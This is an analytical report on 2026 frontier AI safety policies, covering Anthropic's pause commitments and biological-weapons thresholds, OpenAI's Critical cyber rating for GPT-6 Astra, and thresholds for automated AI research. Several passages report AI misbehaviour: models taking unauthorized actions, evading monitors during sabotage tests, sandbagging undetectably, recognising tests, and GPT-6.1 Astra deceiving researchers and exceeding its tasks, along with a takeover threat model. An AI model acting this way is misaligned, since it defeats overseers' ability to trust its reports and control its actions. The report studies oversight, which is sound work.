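The second objection is that Anthropic staff had presented the commitment as firm. In 2023, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the person could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

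Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and had not claimed they would never move. Thomas was more apologetic, admitting that the early text and many employees' statements gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was justified. Thomas called this poor judgment and accepted some of the blame.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views, Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is consistent with Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, which had discussed such escape clauses. But Karnofsky also acknowledged that it had been "easy to get the impression" of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

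The old clause was also narrower than the new policy. The 2024 wording let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, because Anthropic's own model would then add little danger. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is now willing to cross the thresholds first, even if doing so adds a lot of danger. That slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic still promises to hold back if it has a clear lead. Even so, a reader who knew about the footnote could reasonably have expected more restraint than version 3.0 requires.

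Defenders' strongest factual point, which GovAI confirmed, is that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The change weakened what Anthropic would have had to do for more dangerous models. GovAI thought that dropping the pause commitment made the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned the public in a way that a long report admitting the risk and justifying the release would not.

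GovAI's analysts nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one that the company would abandon under pressure. They also worried that if Anthropic kept the pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. This defence is persuasive only if Anthropic would not have paused, which is what people who had believed the promise would object to.

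Chris Painter of METR worried that without a tripwire, danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. GovAI also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. It argued that Anthropic's own logic required it to campaign harder for regulation, because if no company can safely stop alone, only a rule that covers all of them will work.

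In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, though it gave few details. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down".

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic did not give up every promise to delay. In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on what its competitors are doing:

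- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead:** it has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If competitors are careful:** it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can.
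- **If a competitor has a better safeguard:** it has strong evidence that the safeguard significantly reduces risk and that it could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The usual competitor clause, such as OpenAI's, lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. Anthropic's commitments instead require more of the company when its rivals are careful or far behind.

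Anthropic's two promises to delay leave out the case that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of one another, and one competitor has weak safeguards. Neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. A single careless company can therefore release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. The commitments also depend on evidence that Anthropic may never get, because developers rarely know how well their rivals protect unreleased models. The company admitted that it would often have to rely on its best judgment.

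Karnofsky described this part of the policy as a signal of intentions and expected its benefits and drawbacks to be fairly small. A stricter rule, such as pausing unless competitors prove they are safe, might have forced Anthropic into an expensive delay that nobody thought useful. But the weaker version gives a competitor little reason to slow down, since it cannot count on Anthropic to do the same.

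The commitments became more relevant in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Because that threshold is also its definition of a highly capable model, whether it now has a duty to delay depends mainly on its competitors' models and safeguards, which Anthropic itself assesses.

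### Free to pause

On 2 April 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The company said this had also been true under version 3.0. The clarification answered readers who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it did not restore the old promise, because pausing remained optional.

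Anthropic has used this freedom at least twice. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July 2026, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of six weeks or more in training the company's next model. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and that he said the decision was not a response to any incident.

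Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for those models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company had also limited its own employees' use of one model, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January.

The old policy was meant to produce delays like these, and Anthropic made them without a general duty to pause. They count against the prediction that Anthropic would never slow down alone once it dropped the promise. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a long or very expensive pause. Its shares rose about 7 percent after the November announcement. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, and six weeks may not meet that test.

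In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei argued that the field needed to slow down but still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has not published a test for deciding when it would reach that conclusion.

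## Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons: reworded and judged not met

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it released its most capable model to date in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and judged that the model did not meet the reworded threshold. It still added protections against novel weapons, which limit what customers can get from the model but would not stop a government that stole it.

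### The two thresholds

Anthropic calls the lower threshold CB-1. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse. It concerns attackers who already have money and trained scientists but lack a rare kind of expertise.

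Classifiers may be enough to stop a novice who needs weeks of help. But a well-funded team can pay people to find jailbreaks or try to steal the model's weights, so CB-2 calls for stronger defenses.

### Three wordings in fourteen months

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy called the higher threshold CBRN-4. The company has since changed who the attacker is, how much the model must help and how much harm must follow:

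| Version | Attacker | Help from the model | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | "Moderately resourced state programs" | "Substantially uplift" their ability to develop weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "Threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Chemical or biological, with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
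| 3.3 (May 2026), kept in 3.4 (July 2026) | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, from design to deployment | New chemical or biological weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Version 3.0 made the threshold easier to reach by no longer requiring the attacker to be a state. It also made the threshold harder to reach by requiring far more damage and excluding nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic described the version as a comprehensive rewrite and gave no separate reason in its changelog for changing the threshold.

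Anthropic soon decided that the new wording was too broad. In April 2026, in the system card for Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" this model and many others already gave the relevant attackers significant help, simply by making them more productive. The company had meant much greater help, like having a world-leading expert constantly available. It said it would probably revise the policy to make this clear.

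The May revision lowered the required harm to roughly the level of COVID-19, which alone would make the threshold easier to reach. But the threshold is now harder to reach overall, because a model has to let a team do, from start to finish, what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic explained that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz found replacing an expert a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic now considered only that one. A model could also speed up a capable team so much that the team succeeds where it would have failed, without replacing anybody.

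Anthropic had already published the narrower reading in April, so it did not invent it for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models, Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording in version 3.0, the main question left after that finding would have been how destructive the resulting weapon might be.

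### What the tests found

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced attackers produce novel weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. It rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Opus 4.6 was its most capable model at the time, so the finding implied the same for the weaker Opus 4.5. Four months later, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant help.

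| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical errors in biologists' plans for making a difficult virus, out of 18 (below 1.8 is notable) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | Not reported |
| Two long virology tasks (above 80% is notable) | Not reported | 79%, 91% | 81%, 94% | 77%, 91% |
| Virology questions with images (experts average 22.1%) | Not reported | 48% | 57% | 56% |
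| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function, against 57 skilled people | Notably worse than Mythos Preview | Moderately worse than Mythos Preview | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction | Above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction |

The two virology tests in the table concern known weapons, and they no longer distinguish between the newest models. Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's lower scores on the long tasks to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded, and did not think the model had become less capable.

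The RNA test is more relevant to novel weapons, because designing new sequences is an early step towards many of them. One of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a better design than any human participant's. In another test, Mythos 5 had to predict whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. It outperformed the other models tested and, unlike earlier models, was not thrown off by misleading training data. Both tests cover only a small part of making a weapon, so Anthropic relied mainly on exercises with people.

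More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic decided that a 4 from at least a third of them would be a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. In a separate trial, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model.

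The results for Mythos 5 were more worrying. In the exercise that Anthropic considered its strongest evidence for CB-2, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

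Six teams are too few to show that the generalists were better than the specialists. If all six had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places one time in five. But the danger is that generalists could be as good as specialists, and the result fits that possibility well. Every team had the model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved.

Mythos 5 did less well in an exercise on weapons. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical version of the exercise, chemists with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, although one group had just seven chemists and the other three.

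Anthropic reported a pass mark for Mythos Preview's expert ratings but none for these exercises with people. Readers therefore had no preset standard for judging the evidence on which the model had improved most, which was also the hardest to score.

### Why Mythos 5 met the lower threshold but not the higher

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities by default. It said it would have needed "compelling evidence to the contrary" to do otherwise, because it had not ruled out CB-1 for weaker models.

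It called the decision on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the border. Two weaknesses counted most against a finding that the model had crossed:

- **Few new ideas:** the model combined and extended published work well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered novel. It also preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were likelier to work.
- **Poor judgment:** it carried out plans after noticing flaws in them, and gave optimistic estimates that experts repeatedly made it withdraw. It also underestimated how errors build up over a long project.

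Both are reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, whose value lies largely in ideas and judgment. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could help a good team succeed, and Anthropic believed it probably would help. The company also could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work. It gave less weight to impressive test scores because models usually do worse in real work.

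When in doubt, Anthropic therefore treated the model as over the lower threshold but under the higher one. Version 2.2 of the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was below each threshold, which would have been hard to do for a model "near the border".

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably did not meet CB-2. But it objected that the verdict relied on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources on the RNA test, so the model might have scored higher with more resources. Anthropic had let outsiders test an early version for other risks but disclosed no outside testing for biology.

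### The biology safeguards on Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, at first for defending important software.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 classifiers against known weapons on Fable 5 and added broader classifiers against novel ones, which restrict advanced biology research. When the broader classifiers detect a request for such research in Anthropic's apps, an older model, at first Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. When the request comes through the API, the system blocks it unless the developer has set up a fallback.

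At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while staff built more precise classifiers.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that reduced these fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results or help a doctor with clinical work. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Life scientists can apply for looser restrictions on other Claude models through a verification program.

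Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. None of the biology cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. That is mildly reassuring, but the company published only a selection of the cases it had caught.

### Does the verdict matter if the safeguards are there anyway?

This made little difference to Anthropic's customers, because Fable 5's new classifiers already provided the wider protections that the company plans to apply on its own at CB-2. Mowshowitz expects AI companies in general to behave this way, treating an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it is technically below it, and changing or working around the threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He thought Anthropic's release decisions had been good so far, but still wanted companies to honor thresholds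 even when they seemed wrong.

The verdict matters more for protection against theft. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at CB-2 would probably require SL4 security. Mythos 5 had only ASL-3 security, and Anthropic admitted that a determined and sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. It did not think such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. If Anthropic had declared CB-2 met, releasing the model with ASL-3 security would probably have fallen short of its own advice to the industry.

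How much this gap matters depends on how likely states are to try. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated in its August Risk Report that each potential attacker had a 1 to 10 percent chance of attempting a novel weapon, each attempt had a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and each success had a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. Multiplying the high estimates gives 1 in 500 per attacker, so Anthropic's high overall estimate of 1 in 50 per decade is consistent with about ten attackers. Mowshowitz thought the estimate for an attempt was rather low and the estimate for use was far too low, especially for accidental use. Anthropic itself cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programs.

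The verdict can also influence governments and rivals. Harvard's Belfer Center describes safeguards on frontier models in the United States as mostly voluntary, so officials depend heavily on what developers conclude about their own products. A verdict of "not met" gives officials less reason to demand SL4 security. A rival with a similar model could also cite it to justify releasing that model without Fable 5's restrictions, though there is no public evidence that one has. According to The Next Web, Anthropic repeated in August that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers without meeting the threshold, but the verdict alone doesn't convey that possible uplift.

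### A proposal for intermediate warning levels

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, uses the Mythos 5 decision to argue for fixed steps between CB-1 and CB-2. Its main point is that a threshold for making a weapon from start to finish favors the answer "not crossed", even when a company acts in good faith. The company needs evidence about the whole process to say that a model has crossed, so a single missing or doubtful step is enough for it to answer "not crossed". Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so at least one step will nearly always be in doubt.

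The author would keep the existing thresholds and add earlier triggers based on things a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how much they must correct it. Each trigger would call for particular safeguards, chosen before the tests. The company would then have to justify not acting on a bad result. The author does not propose specific levels and says that setting them would take more expertise.

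For example, Anthropic could have committed in advance to stronger security if generalists using a model matched specialists on a task like the crop exercise. Mythos 5 would probably have triggered that commitment. Advance commitments would be especially useful in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous abilities are harder to observe and measure there than in cybersecurity, and that improvising a response would be far more dangerous.

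But a single exercise with six teams could easily set off a false alarm, and companies rarely have time for bigger ones before a release. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are already a type of intermediate level, but when a model passes one, the company only has to assess the model and plan a response. Warning levels would therefore change little unless each one required a safeguard that the company could not later decide to skip.

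## OpenAI's first Critical rating: GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in any category of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Twenty-seven days before Astra's release, it warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It then slowed its work and tightened its security, but it never stopped development completely, and it was still writing the safeguards standard for the Critical level while it developed the model.

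### What a Critical rating required

OpenAI's framework gives two conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and a model has to meet only one of them:

1. With suitable tools and no human help, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. The flaws must be zero-days, meaning that the software's maintainers do not yet know about them.
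2. Given only a high-level goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets.

OpenAI feared that a single person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The instruction makes no exception for small training runs. Another passage requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. These safeguards must work against outsiders, the company's own staff and a misaligned model.

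The framework's long lists of example safeguards apply only to models rated High. When OpenAI published them in April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical.

### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI's response to Astra overlapped with its response to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then gradually restored the work. In early August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

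On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on the model, except where that work already met stricter security controls. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra, but smaller-scale training and tests continued.

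Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI later wrote that the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face attack and was meant to harden its training systems, so not all of the pausing was a response to the Critical finding. It gave no start date, so the two-week pause may have begun before 6 August. OpenAI held back larger runs for longer, but these were for future versions of Astra and did not delay the version it was about to release. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

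In a post on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later.

### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI relied on automated tests, its own security experts and an outside laboratory. For the automated tests, the most useful comparison is with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and rated High, below Critical. The table gives each model's best score. The scores come from OpenAI, except Astra's ExploitGym score, which comes from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

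| Test | Task | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, new version | The same for 20 recently disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in large JavaScript engines | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Build exploits for 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 22.1% | 42.4% |

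The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative of these results. OpenAI warned that Astra had probably seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built the new version from serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score on this version was more than two-thirds lower, but still almost six times as high as GPT-6 Sol's. Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws during the test.

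The expert tests came closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Its experts gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised only for safety and to check the results. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers.

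The security lab Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model. It found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used Irregular's findings to argue for a High rating. Its public explanation follows the first condition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but its own experts had tested two. The explanation gives no pass mark for any of the cybersecurity tests, although OpenAI set numerical thresholds for Critical in biology. The decision was therefore a judgment, and OpenAI chose the stricter rating. It also made a positive finding instead of saying it "cannot rule out" Critical capability,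 which it had not done for its first High ratings in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement.

### The safeguards and who approved them

OpenAI planned for the risk that people would misuse Astra and the risk that it would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. The second risk also existed inside the company, before any release.

For internal work, OpenAI isolated the systems that run model-written code from the internet and from its other networks. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring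 adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Each new version of Astra must also pass alignment tests before employees can use it widely.

For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. The model refused 91.5 percent of a difficult set of hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users can have it review code and fix flaws, but it refuses to build an exploit to prove a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI planned to offer exploit-building first to a small group of testers and later to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. In tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of exploit-building tasks with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access.

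Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and it added defenses against them.

OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra, so that it can stop an agent that appears to go beyond its instructions. However, the monitor runs while the agent is acting, so some harm may occur before the agent is stopped.

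Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that people could learn less from its reasoning. When testers told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors, although a specialized monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt. Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without revealing it. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this on its own initiative, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

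OpenAI considered this acceptable because Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when nobody told it to misbehave. In one test, the company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted easier targets that they were not supposed to attack. Sol attacked the planted targets 55 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But in a simulation of everyday coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8 percent of tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for Sol. A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

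OpenAI staff made the case for the safeguards in an internal report, which the Safety Advisory Group used to make a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. No outside body had to approve the decision. OpenAI published a summary of the report and withheld details that could help attackers.

### Whether a late standard fits the commitment

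OpenAI published no safeguards standard for Critical models in the almost sixteen months between the April 2025 framework and the first warning about Astra. It had prepared better for its first High rating in biology, when it described the planned safeguards a month before releasing ChatGPT agent.

Writing the standard late did not by itself break the framework. If a dangerous model arrives before the standard does, the framework lets the company write the standard afterwards, provided that it stops developing the model until it has done so. OpenAI did not stop completely, and on 18 August some training and testing of Astra was under way because that work met the new controls.

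OpenAI could argue in its defence that the instruction applies only once a model has reached Critical. It did not conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September, and by then it had decided what safeguards it needed. This argument fits the wording, and OpenAI did add the extra protection that the framework requires for a model it expects to reach Critical. But the company had applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex when it was similarly unsure whether they had reached High. It would be odd for doubt to require safeguards at High but not a halt at Critical, where the danger is greater. On OpenAI's reading, a company could also postpone a halt by taking longer to reach a verdict.

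The other defense is that the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August were the missing standard. The framework requires only that the company have "specified" its safeguards, not that it build them or publish them in full. However, on 18 August OpenAI was still describing security requirements that it had "defined and started implementing", and it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. The clearest sign that it considered the requirements settled is that it restarted its large training run on 28 August.

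Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards, while Forlini described a commitment to pause. The framework's text is stricter than Axios reported and supports Forlini's description.

OpenAI also seems to have reached Critical without first making the update it had expected to make. The company was still preparing the update in August, and its announcement of the designation does not mention a new version. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had described the update only as an expectation. But the update would have let outsiders read the standard before the company judged its own model by it. Anthropic similarly began using ASL-3 without having specified the ASL-4 safeguards.

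OpenAI therefore followed the wording of its framework only if "cannot rule out" does not trigger the halt, or if an unfinished set of controls counts as a standard. It came closer to fulfilling the framework's purpose, because it stopped the work it considered least secure.

### A working system or a hurried release

Supporters of such frameworks can cite much of what OpenAI did with Astra. Its tests found the dangerous ability before customers had it, and the company told the public within a day. It then accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI also gave Astra the higher rating even though the evidence was debatable, which is hard to explain if it was trying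 to get around its own rule.

A month is also less hasty than it sounds, because OpenAI had been improving its defenses against hacking misuse since February and already monitored its riskiest internal work. In the public version of Astra, OpenAI withholds the abilities that led to the Critical rating, and defenders benefit from getting a strong tool early.

The main argument against the release is that nobody outside OpenAI had time to check it. The company announced the rating and its approval of the safeguards together, and published the system card, which contained the detailed evidence, when it released the model. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The Institute had limited time and could not finish testing how this would work when the model acts as an agent. In August, Forlini had written that it was difficult to judge the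 new security measures without a full account of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI also revised the system card six days after the release, adding that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Some observers doubted that the slowdown was significant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both delaying some models or pausing some work, but that "neither is stopping."

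The objection about speed is weaker for misuse than for the other dangers, because OpenAI has further protections if a user gets past one, and it can ban the account. Its case that Astra would not misbehave on its own depended much more on alignment tests that the model sometimes recognized and on monitoring that had become less reliable. Unlike Anthropic with ASL-3, OpenAI also did not specify which attackers its security was meant to stop. Anyone who stole the weights would have the Critical abilities without being subject to account bans or monitoring. A published standard and a few more weeks of outside testing would have helped most with these two risks.

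### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been planned for October and was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drew these details from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

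OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, whereas it had based GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on the model's capabilities. The Preparedness Framework sets no level of deception or disobedience above which OpenAI must withhold a model.

OpenAI could make a model with strong hacking abilities safer to release by restricting access and blocking dangerous requests. Those measures work less well for a model that exceeds its instructions, because the model's own good behavior is one of the safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI had written that models with Astra's hacking abilities needed "a very high standard for alignment" and that monitoring could not replace it. Neither report addresses whether GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor. If it was, poor alignment would have undermined the argument that had allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra.

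Shelving the model was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than withdrawing its only top model would have been, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. No capability threshold required the decision, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to hold a model back than of how well its framework works.

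## Thresholds for automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025–2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which it defines mainly as AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this claim on models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model met the threshold. In September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is probably easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold.

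### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

Thresholds for automated AI research concern what happens inside a company when AI does much of the research that produces the next AI. Better models could speed up that research and so produce still better models sooner, a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Most other capability thresholds concern harm that someone might do with a model.

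In its August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic described three ways automated AI research could go badly. An authoritarian government could build a growing lead in AI and turn it into a sudden advantage in war and surveillance. Models with dangerous goals could use the technology they were developing to take control from people. Extreme acceleration of AI progress could also bring on many other risks at once. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how likely these outcomes were, but considered them "at least plausible" once AI could do nearly everything people do in AI research.

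Mowshowitz thought the list was too narrow. He argued that society can only adapt so fast, so rapid progress could be disastrous even if the models had no dangerous goals and nothing in particular went wrong.

Acceleration also weakens a developer's other thresholds. If progress doubles, a safety margin meant to last six months between rounds of testing lasts three.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in automated AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. According to Zinner, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its people may become unable to understand and control some of the company's processes as Claude speeds up the work.

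### Anthropic's definition and its revisions

Anthropic has changed this threshold repeatedly since it introduced it in 2024:

| Policy version | Change to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Splits it into two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up the rate of effective scaling |
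| 3.0 (February 2026) | Covers research in several important fields, with AI research as an early proxy for the others |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Changes how Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Excludes cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing down |

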